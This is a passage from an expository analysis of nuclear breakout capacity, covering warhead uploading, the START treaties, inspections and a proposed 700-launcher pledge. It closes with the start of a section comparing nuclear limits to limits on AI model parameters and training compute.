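3. Its leaders would act on that advantage, by attacking or by making threats.

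Breakout makes a first strike attractive only if all three premises are true. An arms race can start even if they aren't all true, because a government may build more weapons out of fear that they are.

### Could one side load its warheads before the other responded?

Loading missiles takes months or years. Crews can load bombers sooner, but bombers are too slow for a surprise attack. A rival that noticed the loading could protect itself without matching it, by sending more submarines to sea and putting bombers on alert, which takes much less time than reloading several hundred missiles.

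Smith is more worried about a race to upload. He argues that New START gave each side an incentive to upload competitively in a crisis because it left stored warheads unlimited. Even if neither side was planning an attack, each could see the other loading warheads, fear falling behind and start loading its own.

In *A world without nuclear weapons?*, Schelling (2009) recalls that Cold War strategists had two partly contradictory wishes for emergency measures in a crisis. They wanted the measures to be unnoticeable, so as not to alarm the enemy, but also visible enough that the enemy could tell when they were not happening. On balance, they preferred to keep mobilization to a minimum. Uploading satisfies neither wish, because a rival might see convoys and open silos but would have to guess how many warheads crews were loading. Loading would also temporarily weaken the side that did it, because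 its submarines would have to be in port, where they are much easier to destroy than at sea.

The slow pace of uploading is therefore good evidence against a surprise breakout, but weaker evidence against Smith's scenario, since a crisis lasting months would give both sides time to compete.

### What the extra warheads could destroy

Suppose Russia aimed two warheads at each of the 400 American silos that hold missiles, and each warhead had an 80 percent chance of destroying its target. A silo would survive only if both warheads failed, and the chance of that is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 percent:

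Surviving silos = 400 × 0.2² = 16

This attack would use 800 warheads, about half of the estimated 1,596 that Russian missiles now carry. The table shows the effect of aiming more or fewer warheads at each silo.

| Warheads per silo | Warheads used | Silos left | Silos destroyed by the last 400 warheads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 80 | 320 |
| 2 | 800 | 16 | 64 |
| 3 | 1,200 | 3 | 13 |
| 4 | 1,600 | Fewer than 1 | 2 or 3 |

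Russia could add an estimated 424 warheads to its missiles, enough to aim a third warhead at every American silo. Compared with an attack using two warheads per silo, this would destroy only about 13 more American missiles, each carrying one warhead. If each Russian warhead had a 60 percent chance of success, the third warhead would destroy about 38 more missiles instead of 13, reducing the number of surviving silos from 64 to about 26.

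The calculation assumes that every warhead succeeds or fails independently and that the American missiles stay in their silos. The Heritage Foundation's *America's Strategic Deterrent* points out that the United States could instead launch them before the attacking warheads arrived. Russia therefore could not be sure of destroying them first. The option to launch early helps to deter an attack, but in a crisis a president who relied on it would have only minutes to decide, and the warning might be false.

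Submarines change the result much more. If the Navy had only eight of its 14 submarines at sea, all equally loaded, they would carry about 550 warheads. If Russia then destroyed every bomber and every submarine in port and attacked each silo with two warheads, the United States would have about 570 warheads left. With three warheads per silo, it would have about 557. Extra warheads are of little use against a submarine at sea because the attacker does not know where to aim them.

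A breakthrough in tracking submarines would therefore matter far more than Russian uploading. *Why US strategic nuclear forces must expand after New START* (Amato, 2026) warns that quantum sensors, unmanned vehicles and other new technologies could affect American nuclear forces in unknown ways. American uploading would increase the damage from such a breakthrough. If the Navy loaded all 1,920 of its warheads, each of the 14 submarines would carry about 137 instead of 69, so losing one submarine would mean losing about twice as many warheads.

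Uploading American missiles would also make their silos more attractive targets. With 400 warheads, Russia could aim two at each of 200 silos and destroy 192 missiles. The United States would lose 192 warheads if each missile carried one, fewer than Russia had used, but 576 if each carried three. The Obama administration's 2010 Nuclear Posture Review argued that returning to single warheads would improve stability. CSIS's *The Case for Re-MIRVing America's ICBMs* acknowledges this objection but favors uploading, partly as a hedge against better missile defenses.

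### The American assessments of 2010 and 2012

The US government twice examined what Russia could gain by breaking out of New START, and both times found that it would gain little. The State Department sent Congress a classified report in July 2010, and The Washington Times (2010) obtained an unclassified section. The department called the benefits of Russian cheating or breakout "questionable" and expected little or no effect on the ability of American forces to retaliate. It added that Russia would suffer financially and politically, and that the United States could respond by uploading large numbers of warheads.

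General Kevin Chilton, then head of US Strategic Command, told the Senate that he agreed. James Miller, a senior Pentagon official, testified that even large-scale cheating would not affect submarines at sea or bombers on alert. Senator John McCain asked what the point of a treaty was if cheating had no consequences. Chilton then said that it would have an effect, but that the United States was in a good position and would detect significant cheating.

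A reasonable answer to McCain's question is that a treaty can save money and provide information about the other side's forces even if violating it would not let anyone win a war. But the exchange shows that the government's case depended mostly on American submarines and much less on the treaty.

The Defense Department reached a similar conclusion in a May 2012 report to Congress, prepared with the Director of National Intelligence. According to the declassified version, quoted in FAS's article *DOD*, Russia could not gain a "militarily significant advantage" through any plausible expansion of its strategic forces, even by cheating or breakout. The main reason was that some Ohio-class submarines are always at sea.

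The Pentagon defined strategic stability as each side's assured ability to inflict unacceptable damage after the other attempted a disarming first strike. Under this definition, a Russian buildup matters only if it could prevent American retaliation. The Senate had taken a broader view when it approved New START, asking the president to regulate American reductions so that Russia's forces never exceeded American ones by enough to endanger national security. The Pentagon's definition does not cover other effects of a large Russian lead, which might worry allies or encourage Moscow to take risks even if American submarines were safe.

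Critics of New START focused on what Russia could prepare without being caught. In a 2010 critique published by the Heritage Foundation, the New START Working Group objected that the treaty had dropped START I's limits on throw-weight and on the number of warheads in flight tests. It thought this could allow "almost unlimited cheating". Smith asked whether Russia wanted to extend the treaty partly to preserve its lawful breakout options, although he acknowledged that Russia appeared to have complied.

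These objections show that the United States could not measure or limit Russian capacity very well, but they do not explain how additional warheads would help Russia find the submarines. Korda argued in 2023 that the Pentagon's reasoning still held despite China's buildup. That reasoning does hold for retaliation, but neither assessment dealt with an American attempt to threaten Russian and Chinese forces at once.

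### Would leaders act on an advantage?

The usual reason for wanting a numerical advantage is damage limitation, which means destroying an enemy's nuclear weapons before they can be used. A president who could do this might have more freedom to threaten escalation, including on behalf of an ally. The Arms Control Association's *Rebuttals to Common Arguments for Deploying More U.S. Strategic Warheads* (2025) quotes the first Trump administration's nuclear review, which says that limiting damage has been part of American policy for decades.

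James Acton, a nuclear policy scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, doubts that leaders think this way. He thinks the historical evidence suggests that they regard any nuclear exchange as devastating and do not distinguish between better and worse outcomes. He made this argument at a discussion of his book on deep reductions, which the endowment summarized in *Deterrence During Disarmament* (Acton and Parasiliti 2011). He also thinks scholars exaggerate how easily one country could destroy another's nuclear forces.

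Public statements support the same conclusion, but they are weaker evidence, because leaders planning to exploit an advantage would also have good reason to make them. In *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*, an article from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, Blinova (2026) reports that Trump, Putin and Xi reaffirmed at their November 2026 summit in Shenzhen that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought.

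The Arms Control Association cautions that no analyst can guarantee that a leader under extreme stress would behave rationally, even if the other side had a clear advantage. This is a reason not to rely on damage limitation, but it also means that Acton's historical evidence cannot rule out a desperate or mistaken first strike.

The case that breakout is dangerous is stronger for an American breakout against China than for a Russian breakout against the United States. China lacks a secure submarine force, according to the association, so its ability to retaliate depends largely on land-based missiles. Inkstick's *After New START How Many Nuclear Weapons Is Enough* cites an estimate that an attack on China's silos alone would take about 700 warheads, which is consistent with aiming two at each of 350 silos. The United States could add nearly twice that many warheads to its missiles.

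According to a 2020 model cited by the association, China's chance in 2025 of landing at least one warhead on the United States after absorbing a first strike would be more than 90 percent if its forces were on full alert, but only 40 percent on an ordinary day. The model predates the discovery of the new silo fields, so the chance is probably higher now. But such a gap between full alert and an ordinary day is bad for crisis stability, because it gives China a strong reason to raise its alert level early and an attacker a reason to strike before it does.

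China could reduce the danger to its missiles by preparing to launch them as soon as it detected an attack. The association warns that this would create another risk, because American missiles might hit the systems China uses to command its nuclear forces during a conventional war, and Beijing could mistake the strikes for the start of a nuclear attack.

### Stored warheads as a hedge

Defenders of the American reserve consider it stabilizing. They see stored warheads as a hedge against an unexpected threat or a technical failure. A government that can put warheads back on missiles will accept a lower deployed number than one that has to keep every warhead it might need deployed. If a defect disabled the 400 land-based missiles, for example, the Navy could replace their warheads with the 400 to 500 it could realistically add to its submarines.

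The State Department used this argument in 2010 when it cited American uploading as a response to Russian breakout. A reserve may also discourage the other side from starting a race, because any lead would be temporary. This requires both sides to have reserves they can load at similar speeds. But American upload capacity is more than twice Russia's, and the Arms Control Association thinks Russia might build more missiles to close the gap.

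Reif (2026), a former Pentagon official, points out in *Deterrence in a two-peer world requires prudence* that warheads loaded to deter China would no longer be available as a hedge against delays in replacing old missiles or faults in a type of warhead. He therefore asks why the United States should load them in peacetime when it could do so in a crisis, though he acknowledges that a crisis might not leave enough time. The slowness of uploading, which makes Russian breakout less threatening, also makes the American hedge less useful.

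Stored warheads are also vulnerable. Schelling criticized proposals to separate warheads from missiles because an attacker could then disable a weapon by destroying the missile, the warhead or the transport between them. The 480 American bomber weapons in New Mexico, for example, share a single underground complex. The reserve is therefore valuable against a threat that develops over months or years, but would add little to retaliation after a surprise attack.

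### Rearmament races at low numbers

The same reserve matters more when deployed forces are small. If two countries have 1,500 warheads each and one adds 200, its lead is 13 percent. If they have 100 each and one adds 200, it has three times as many as its rival. Suppose the rival keeps its 100 warheads on single-warhead missiles in silos. If each attacking warhead has the same 80 percent chance of destroying a silo, an attack with 100 warheads would leave 20 silos, while an attack with 300 would leave about one.

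Schelling examined the extreme case, a world that has abolished nuclear weapons. He argued that no country could abolish the ability to make them, so the important question would be how many weapons each government could produce and how soon. He compared this to asking whether Switzerland has an army, and wrote that it did not really have one but could have one tomorrow if it decided to today.

If a major war seemed likely, every former nuclear power would have to assume that the others were rearming. The first to finish a few weapons might use them to destroy its rivals' nuclear facilities, or demand that the rivals surrender or admit inspectors. Governments would therefore keep rearmament plans on high alert and prepare to attack each other's facilities. "Every crisis would be a nuclear crisis," Schelling wrote. He saw one possible way out, an agreement among the rivals to rebuild small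 arsenals together under the inspections that had supervised disarmament.

Schelling argued against eliminating nuclear weapons, but he thought large reductions made sense. His reasoning does not show that a few hundred weapons would be as unstable as none. A country with a few hundred can protect some of them to retaliate with, while a disarmed country has none, so the first weapons built could be decisive.

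*Deterrence During Disarmament* (Acton 2011) argues that arsenal size has little to do with many of the dangers that people associate with low numbers. Its evidence includes the small American and Soviet arsenals of the early Cold War and the long experience of China, France and Britain. Crisis stability depends more on whether the weapons can survive an attack. In the example above, a country that kept half of its 100 warheads on submarines at sea would still have about 50 after an attack with either 100 or 300 warheads.

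Acton nevertheless considers rearmament probably the most serious problem with deep reductions. In the discussion of his book, he said its likelihood depends on military doctrine, the balance of conventional forces, and how well outsiders can see into nuclear weapons plants. A country that is losing ground in conventional forces may rebuild its nuclear arsenal to compensate, even if its rival has kept every promise.

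Sagan (2009), in *Shared responsibilities for nuclear disarmament*, replied to Schelling and to Charles Glaser, who had also written about the instability of small numbers of weapons. Sagan agreed that rearmament could cause a crisis but thought the prospect of it could also deter one, because each former nuclear power would know that if it rearmed, the others could too. He also expected governments to enforce a ban more strictly in a disarmed world. Some leaders now tolerate a new nuclear power because they trust their own weapons to deter it, but without those weapons they would have more to fear from a violator.

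Sagan quoted the British strategist Michael Quinlan, who thought that deterrence without weapons required a worldwide and farsighted wisdom that nobody should count on. Sagan replied that a world with many nuclear arsenals requires even more wisdom, and that mistakes there would be worse. His comparison of the consequences is fair, but it does not address Schelling's point about speed. Sagan's solution also depends on monitoring that can detect when a country has started to rearm. Schelling doubted that inspectors could find hidden bomb material, since enough plutonium for a weapon would fit in the freezer compartment of his refrigerator.

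### Does the United States need more warheads to deter Russia and China together?

American strategists used to assume that a force large enough for Russia would also be enough for China. But the Pentagon thinks China's arsenal could grow from about 1,000 warheads in 2030 to as many as 1,500 by 2035. In October 2023 a bipartisan congressional commission recommended preparing to load reserve warheads onto launchers once New START expired, and the Biden administration left the decision to its successor.

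Weaver (2026), in *Is extending the New START limits in the US national security interest?*, argues that the United States will eventually need to go significantly above the treaty's limits unless it abandons some long-standing goals. These are to deter war, reassure allies and achieve American objectives if deterrence fails. Lyons (2026), in *Beyond Strategic Sufficiency*, likewise argues that planners should judge the force by whether it can deter both rivals at the same time. Advocates of a larger force give different numbers:

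- Amato recommends about 2,400 deployed warheads in the near term.
- Payne and Schneider (2025), in *Deterrence Requirements and Low-Cost Nuclear Upload Options*, estimate that uploading could put about 2,626 warheads on missiles, of which 1,626 would be on submarines and 1,000 on land. The figure for land is higher than the 800 warheads that Kristensen and colleagues think are available for those missiles.
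- Heritage Foundation's *The U.S. Nuclear Arsenal of 2050* proposes 3,500 deployed strategic warheads and 1,125 shorter-range weapons by 2050.

Amato does not think the United States has to match Russia and China combined. He argues that an arsenal's total can look sufficient while leaving a president with few options. Some targets require a fast missile, and there may be too few of them for two wars. A missile aimed at one rival may have to fly over another. Some bombers would be lost in conventional fighting before they were needed for a nuclear mission. But Amato notes that extra warheads can shorten a missile's range, so uploading would not solve all of these problems.

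Opponents cite a 2013 Pentagon review, which found that the United States could meet its main deterrence goals with up to one-third fewer deployed weapons than New START allowed, or about 500 below the treaty's limit of 1,550 warheads. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear arms control and disarmament after New START* says this conclusion still holds. Reif more cautiously infers that the surplus gives the United States some room to deal with China in the near term. He thinks the case for holding steady would be stronger if China stopped at 1,000 warheads, and accepts that the United States might need more if China reached or exceeded the top of current projections.

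Five hundred warheads would be ample for retaliation, since they could do enormous damage to Chinese cities and industry, but they would fall short of the 700 that an attack on China's silos might require. To cover those silos without taking any of the old 1,550 warheads away from other targets, the United States would need about 2,250, close to Amato's figure. Much of the dispute is therefore about damage limitation. Reif asks whether the United States needs the same ability to limit damage from both rivals, or could settle for threatening one of them with intolerable losses.

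New launchers matter more here than uploading (putting more warheads on existing missiles) because they add targets. Kofman (2026) observes in *Running to Stand Still* that Russian uploading would not give the United States any additional launchers to destroy. He quotes Frank Miller, an expert on nuclear policy, as saying that Russian uploading "doesn't bother me one bit". China's new silos, by contrast, added hundreds of possible targets.

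The two sides also disagree about how Russia and China would react. The Arms Control Association doubts that Russia would accept having fewer deployed warheads than the United States, and notes that Russia could keep its missile production lines running for a few more years. Korda thinks a larger American force could lead China to expand its own further, which could in turn affect India and Pakistan. Kofman thinks an arms race is less likely because Russia has a weak economy, builds submarines and bombers slowly, and mainly wants to preserve parity and its ability to retaliate. But he expects Russia to match American increases as cheaply as it can, probably by uploading.

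The argument was still going on October 28, 2026, when Balzer (2026) wrote in *A Note on Uploading Nuclear Warheads* that the Trump administration would be right to upload. The same day, the online magazine Inkstick published the opposite view in *No, the US Doesn't Need More Nuclear Weapons* (2026). The United States could pass 2,400 deployed warheads within about six months, so it could wait and still take Amato's option later, but it would risk having less warning than that.

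## Ways to reduce breakout capacity

A breakout needs empty places on missiles or bombers, and stored warheads to fill them. A treaty can reduce either one, or it can lengthen the preparation. Breakout capacity is limited by whichever is smaller, so cutting only the larger one may achieve nothing. The 14 American missile submarines, for example, have room for 2,240 warheads, but the Navy has only about 1,920 for them. Retiring two submarines would remove 320 places and still leave room for every warhead, while destroying 320 warheads would reduce the number the submarines could carry in a breakout by 320.

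The table applies several remedies to the imaginary country used earlier to define breakout. The country has 100 missiles, which each carry one warhead but can carry up to three, and 150 warheads in storage. Preparation takes three months, and crews then load ten warheads a month.

| Remedy | Empty places | Stored warheads | Breakout capacity | Months to add them all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 150 | 150 | 18 |
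| Destroy 50 missiles and their launchers, and move their warheads to the other 50 missiles | 50 | 150 | 50 | 8 |
| Replace every missile with a type that can hold only one warhead | 0 | 150 | 0 | None to add |
| Cap all warheads, including stored ones, at 150 and destroy the surplus | 200 | 50 | 50 | 8 |
| Make preparation take nine months | 200 | 150 | 150 | 24 |

### Destroying launchers

START I required each side to destroy the silos, submarine tubes and bombers it gave up, but only a few of the missiles and none of the warheads. By September 1995 the United States had destroyed 120 silos and 320 launch tubes on 20 submarines, according to *START II Treaty* (1995), the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's report on ratifying the next treaty. Destroying launchers is the easiest remedy to verify, because satellites can observe a silo being demolished and would detect an attempt to rebuild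 it.

Destroying launchers costs money, which was a serious problem for Russia in the 1990s. It also concentrates the remaining warheads on fewer launchers. Under START II, the US Navy planned to carry 1,680 warheads on 14 submarines, with 24 missiles each and five warheads per missile. Nine submarines with fully loaded missiles could have carried the same number, and destroying the other five would have removed nearly all the unused room for warheads on submarine missiles. But an enemy would then have had fewer submarines to find, and the committee was already worried that only eight to ten of the 14 would be at sea at any time. Taking warheads off missiles kept more submarines in service and was also cheaper, according to an official American analysis reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists.

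### START II and the ban on land-based MIRVs

START II, signed in January 1993, would have banned land-based missiles with more than one warhead. It would also have limited each side to 3,000 to 3,500 deployed warheads, of which submarines could carry no more than 1,750. The treaty was meant mainly to improve crisis stability, because missiles with several warheads are tempting targets for a first strike.

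President George H. W. Bush proposed the ban on land-based missiles with multiple warheads in January 1992. President Yeltsin accepted the principle but thought the terms were unfair, because Russia had most of its warheads on land and the United States would keep its lead in submarines and bombers. The United States then agreed to cut its submarine warheads more deeply. In December it also let Russia keep 105 of its 170 SS-19 missiles, with one warhead each instead of six. Russia had to give up all of its much larger SS-18 missiles but could reuse 90 of their 154 silos for smaller missiles.

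A ban on MIRVs can eliminate breakout capacity on land if countries destroy the old missiles, as Russia would have done with the SS-18. The 154 SS-18 silos held missiles that could carry 1,540 warheads. To keep Russia from putting such missiles back, the treaty limited the width of the missile canisters allowed in the converted silos and let American inspectors check the conversions.

If countries comply with the ban only by removing warheads, their missiles still have empty places where warheads could be put back. START II prohibited reloading these missiles, but it dropped START I's requirement to destroy their re-entry vehicle platforms. The next table uses the forces that the Congressional Research Service expected under START II, as reported by the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. The maximum loads are the numbers of warheads the missiles carried before the cuts.

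| Missiles | Number | Warheads under START II | Maximum load | Empty places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Minuteman III | 500 | 500 | 1,500 | 1,000 |
| US Trident II | 336 | 1,680 | 2,688 | 1,008 |
| Russian SS-19 | 105 | 105 | 630 | 525 |
| Russian submarine missiles | 248 | 1,712 | 1,712 | 0 |

The United States would have had 2,008 empty places on its missiles and Russia 525. The treaty did not require either side to destroy the warheads it removed, so the United States could have kept enough to fill many of its empty places.

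Bombers would have added to the American advantage. START II let each side move up to 100 bombers to conventional missions without modifying them, and return them to nuclear missions once, with 90 days' notice. The committee expected the United States to move all its B-1Bs to conventional missions. Together they could carry about 1,500 nuclear weapons. But the treaty required nuclear storage sites to be at least 100 kilometers from these bombers' bases, which would have slowed their return to nuclear missions a little.

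Russian critics complained about this unequal ability to rebuild, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Strategic Arms Control* (1997). They also objected to American missile defenses, the cost of the reductions and the expansion of NATO. The dispute over missile defenses ended START II, and Russia formally withdrew on June 14, 2002, according to the Atomic Archive's summary, *Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty II (1993)*.

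### Destroying and capping stored warheads

At their Helsinki summit in March 1997, Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin tried to meet some of the Russian objections. They extended START II's deadline by five years, to the end of 2007, and agreed on the outline of a START III treaty with a lower ceiling of 2,000 to 2,500 deployed warheads. START III would also have covered stored warheads, with measures to make each side's inventory more transparent and to destroy warheads. The *Russia-United States Joint Statement on Parameters on Future Reduction in Nuclear Forces* (Public Papers of the Presidents, 1997) included among its aims "prevention of a rapid increase in the number of warheads", which is in effect the prevention of breakout.

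The lower ceiling alone could have increased breakout capacity if the United States had met it by taking more warheads off its missiles. Destroying the removed warheads would have reduced the number in storage, which is the other term of the formula. This step would still have been partly reversible, because the plutonium from a dismantled warhead can go into a new one, so the presidents also agreed to consider transparency in nuclear materials.

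The two governments never worked out how to do any of this. Negotiations could not begin until START II entered into force, and after the summit the American government had still not decided what to propose, according to a text published by the Acronym Institute. Hadley (1998) compared how arms-control texts used "warhead" and its Russian equivalents, and concluded that negotiators would also need a more precise term if they wanted to cover the nuclear explosive itself.

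A ceiling on all warheads would go further than a program to destroy some of them. It would limit stored warheads to the difference between the ceiling and the number deployed. Suppose the United States and Russia each accepted a total of 2,500:

- The United States has about 1,670 deployed strategic warheads and 100 bombs in Europe, so it could keep 730 in storage instead of 1,930.
- Russia has about 1,796 deployed strategic warheads, so it could keep 704 others instead of 2,604.

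The United States would have to give up 1,200 warheads and Russia 1,900. The Russian cut would be harder to negotiate, because about 1,800 of Russia's warheads are for shorter-range weapons (its stockpile of 4,400 minus the 2,606 assigned to strategic forces). If Russia kept all its shorter-range warheads, it would have room for only about 700 strategic ones. Both countries would also lose much of their hedge against technical failures.

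In 2020 the first Trump administration would extend New START only if Russia agreed to negotiate limits on all warheads. Vaddi and Acton (2020), in *A ReSTART for U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control*, opposed adding shorter-range weapons to the next treaty. They expected that inspectors would need intrusive access to bases in Russia, the United States and allied countries, and that the inspections would take years to design. The Biden administration extended New START in 2021 without a limit on all warheads.

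### How inspections can expose a country's forces

Counting stored warheads could make the country that owns them easier to attack. Inspectors have to see enough to detect cheating, but they may also learn where weapons are, how guards protect them and what other secrets a base holds. A rival might then prefer attacking to keeping the agreement. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this problem has prevented many arms-control agreements.

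Their model has two thresholds. The chance of detecting a violation has to be high enough to deter cheating, which sets a minimum level of access for inspectors. The access also has to be limited enough that the inspecting side does not gain a tempting military advantage, which sets a maximum. An agreement is possible only if:

Minimum access that deters cheating ≤ maximum access that is safe to grant

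Suppose deterring a country from cheating requires a 60 percent chance of catching it each year. The two sides can make a deal if the country can safely allow inspections that provide a 70 percent chance, but not if it can safely allow only 40 percent. In the model, if inspections revealed nothing of military use, a country could safely accept perfect monitoring, and the two sides could always agree, even if the temptation to cheat was very strong.

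Sometimes a country can detect cheating well enough without any access. A proposal similar to SALT I failed in 1964, and Coe and Vaynman attribute SALT I's later success to better satellites. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty needed inspectors because its missiles were small and mobile. The United States first proposed inspections at any time and place, but then decided it could not accept them itself. The final treaty gave inspectors narrower access. For example, a sensor at one missile factory could identify banned missiles as they left, but did not reveal the design of the permitted ones.

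Stored warheads are harder to verify than those missiles. They are small enough to move by truck, and they are kept on some of a country's most heavily guarded bases. If inspectors visited only declared sites, they could not rule out a hidden store elsewhere. Letting them go anywhere would reveal a great deal about the country's defenses.

The danger also differs between countries. The United States would reveal little by confirming that it keeps bomber weapons in New Mexico, because the site is already public, and an attack on its storage sites would miss the hundreds of warheads it has at sea. China would risk much more, because it has only about 600 warheads (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, 2026) and keeps most of them apart from its missiles. A full list of its storage sites would show an attacker where nearly the whole arsenal is.

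A high ceiling makes verification somewhat easier. Coe and Vaynman note that a limit of 100 weapons needs less monitoring than a complete ban, because a few hidden weapons would matter less. By the same reasoning, 100 hidden warheads would add only 4 percent to an arsenal at a ceiling of 2,500, too few to change the balance much.

The Carnegie Endowment (2021) proposed starting with inspections of storage sites that hold no warheads. The United States and Russia would choose two to five pairs of sites by mutual consent. Inspectors would arrive within 60 days and have 12 hours to examine rooms, vehicles and containers. The hosts could cover sensitive objects, and inspectors could use radiation detectors to check that nothing covered was nuclear. The visits would expose very little because the sites would hold no warheads. Inspectors could prove that a site was empty but could not establish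 how many warheads were elsewhere. The visits would therefore not reduce breakout capacity by themselves, but they would give both sides practice for a treaty that reduced it.

Fear of exposure is a better explanation for the absence of warhead counting than for the failure of START II. Russia and the United States had agreed on inspections for START II, which even let inspectors look inside the weapons bays of the secret B-2 bomber with some parts covered. The treaty still failed, mostly over missile defenses, which Coe and Vaynman's model does not include.

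### Permanent conversions and the ReSTART proposal

Making conversions harder to reverse mainly lengthens the time a state needs to prepare for breakout, but a conversion that no shipyard could undo in practice would remove the spare launch capacity altogether. Vaddi and Acton included harder-to-reverse conversions in ReSTART, their proposed successor to New START. They thought the United States had acted in good faith when it disabled four missile tubes on each submarine, but that Washington would probably have complained if Russia had done the same.

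ReSTART proposed shortening or narrowing each converted tube so that a ballistic missile could no longer fit. The Navy had already done this on the four submarines it converted to carry cruise missiles, and Russia had accepted the result. Inspectors could confirm the change by looking down into the tube. The Navy would have had to redo all 56 disabled tubes this way or count them toward the limit again. Because the Navy already has more places for warheads than it has warheads, the main benefit would have been to settle the dispute with Russia.

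Bombers have no equivalent fix, because their attachment points for nuclear weapons also hold conventional ones. Russia wanted the converted B-52Hs moved to bases without nuclear facilities, and the United States refused. Vaddi and Acton would have accepted the existing B-52H conversions but required new types of conventional bomber to use separate bases.

ReSTART kept New START's three kinds of ceiling but proposed no numbers, because Vaddi and Acton thought governments would set those through military reviews and bargaining. They wanted the ceilings to allow fewer warheads per delivery vehicle than New START, which allowed 1,550 warheads on 700 vehicles, or about 2.2 each. A lower ratio would push Russia to put fewer warheads on its vulnerable silo-based missiles. Vaddi and Acton would have preferred to ban multiple warheads on those missiles but did not expect Russia to agree, because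 putting several warheads on each missile is a cheap way to keep up with the United States.

A lower ratio of warheads to delivery vehicles would make silos less attractive targets, but it could increase breakout capacity. Suppose a treaty kept the limit of 700 vehicles and cut the warhead limit to 1,050, or 1.5 warheads per vehicle. A country at the old limits could comply by moving 500 warheads into storage. It would then have 500 more empty places on its vehicles and the stored warheads to fill them. Vaddi and Acton hoped Russia might instead buy fewer of its heavy Sarmat missiles and rely more on mobile ones. ReSTART would not have required this, and it set no limit on stored warheads.

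The design would still have closed some other gaps by counting intercontinental glide missiles, nuclear-powered torpedoes and, automatically, any new kind of strategic weapon. Under New START, a country could only raise the question of a new weapon, and the other side could deploy it while they argued. Verification would have closely followed New START's.

Vaddi and Acton considered the proposal technically feasible and saw poor relations between Washington and Moscow as the biggest obstacle. They advised leaving out China, shorter-range weapons and missile defenses, because they thought the alternative to a treaty on American and Russian strategic weapons was no limits at all. They were right about the risk of having no limits, since New START expired in 2026 with no successor. But their advice to leave out China has become harder for Washington to accept as the Chinese arsenal has grown.

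### Lewis's proposal for a limit of 700

At their Shenzhen summit on November 19, 2026, Presidents Trump, Xi and Putin promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date for it. Their declaration did not mention negotiations on nuclear reductions, which China has consistently rejected because its arsenal is much smaller, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Putin acknowledged that the declaration did not set ambitious goals.

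Two days later Jeffrey Lewis, an arms-control analyst, suggested something for the three governments to discuss. In Lewis (2026), in *The 700 Club*, each president would pledge to stay at or below 700 deployed land-based missiles, submarine missiles and heavy bombers as long as the other two did. This was one of New START's three ceilings. Lewis's table shows that all three countries are already below it:

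| | Land-based missiles | Submarine missiles | Heavy bombers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, September 2022 | 396 | 220 | 43 | 659 |
| Russia, September 2022 | 310 | About 160 | Up to 70 | 540 |
| China, 2025 | 400 | Up to 72 | About 20 | About 492 |
| China, if every launcher is loaded | 550 | Up to 72 | About 20 | About 642 |

The American and Russian totals are the last that the two countries exchanged. The Chinese figures for submarines and bombers are Lewis's own estimates.

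The pledge would not require any of the three countries to dismantle anything, and their numbers of delivery vehicles are much closer than their numbers of warheads. Lewis thinks the pledge needs no inspections because satellites can count missiles and bombers. Each government would only have to state which of its systems counted. In 2009 the United States proposed a similar pledge to keep to START I's limits after that treaty expired. Russia refused, partly because it could not admit foreign inspectors without a ratified treaty, a problem that a pledge without inspections avoids.

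The case for doing without inspections is strongest for China. Satellites cannot reliably show whether a closed silo is empty, but China would be below the limit of 700 even if every silo were full. The United States could exceed the limit, because it has 450 silos, 280 usable submarine tubes and 60 nuclear-capable bombers, or 790 in all. Russia and China would have to trust that at least 90 of these were empty or out of service, or watch for missile deliveries. A small American excess would probably not matter much, and Lewis does not intend the limit to be applied precisely.

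Lewis concedes that the pledge would not cap warheads and so would not stop China from moving toward parity. SALT I did not cap warheads either, which allowed them to multiply. The table below shows estimates of how far warhead numbers could rise under the new limit.

| | Deployed now | With existing warheads | With new production |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,670 | 3,500 | 3,500 |
| Russia | 1,796 | 2,606 | 3,086 |
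| China | Up to 34 | About 600 | 1,916 |
| **Total** | **About 3,500** | **About 6,700** | **About 8,500** |

The estimates rest on these assumptions:

- The United States deploys 400 land-based missiles, 240 submarine missiles and 60 bombers, exactly 700 in all. These can carry all 3,500 of its available strategic warheads. It makes no more.
- Russia fills its existing missiles and bombers, then uses its 160 unused places under the limit for new missiles with three warheads each, which adds 480.
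- China first deploys every warhead it has. It then expands to 608 land-based missiles with three warheads each, and puts one warhead on each of its 72 submarine missiles and 20 bombers.

The Chinese figure depends most on how many warheads each missile carries. China could have at most 700 warheads if it put one on each launcher, but with three on each land-based missile it could pass the 1,500 that the Pentagon thinks it might have by 2035. The United States could more than double its deployed warheads without breaking the pledge, so the limit would hardly reduce American breakout capacity.

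The pledge would do more to prevent new construction. Lewis expects China's growth to push the United States first to load more warheads and later to build more missiles and bombers, with Russia following. Governments find it hard to stop such programs once they have planned them, so he wants a limit in place while the three countries talk. Under the pledge, China could add only 58 missiles or bombers beyond those its present launchers can hold. But New START's definition of "deployed" leaves out empty silos, and the pledge would not include that treaty's separate ceiling of 800 on launchers and bombers, so China could keep digging silos unless the three governments agreed to count empty ones too.

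## Limits on the size and training of an AI model

A limit on an AI model could apply to its number of parameters, the computation used to train it, or its pretraining loss, which measures how badly it predicts text. All three are easier to measure than capability, which is what regulators want to limit. But a developer can often make a model more capable without changing the limited number, much as the United States added thousands of warheads under SALT I without adding a launcher.

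Developers train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large collection of text. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks such as writing code, and the training software rewards good answers. A limit that covers only pretraining leaves the developer free to do more reinforcement learning.

### Counting parameters

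Anyone with a copy of a model can count its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Deciding which ones to count is harder. Many large models divide most of their parameters into groups called experts and use only a few groups for each token. Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot released for download in January 2026, has about 1 trillion parameters but uses only about 32 billion of them, or 3 percent, for any one token. Engineers call the parameters used for a given token the active parameters.

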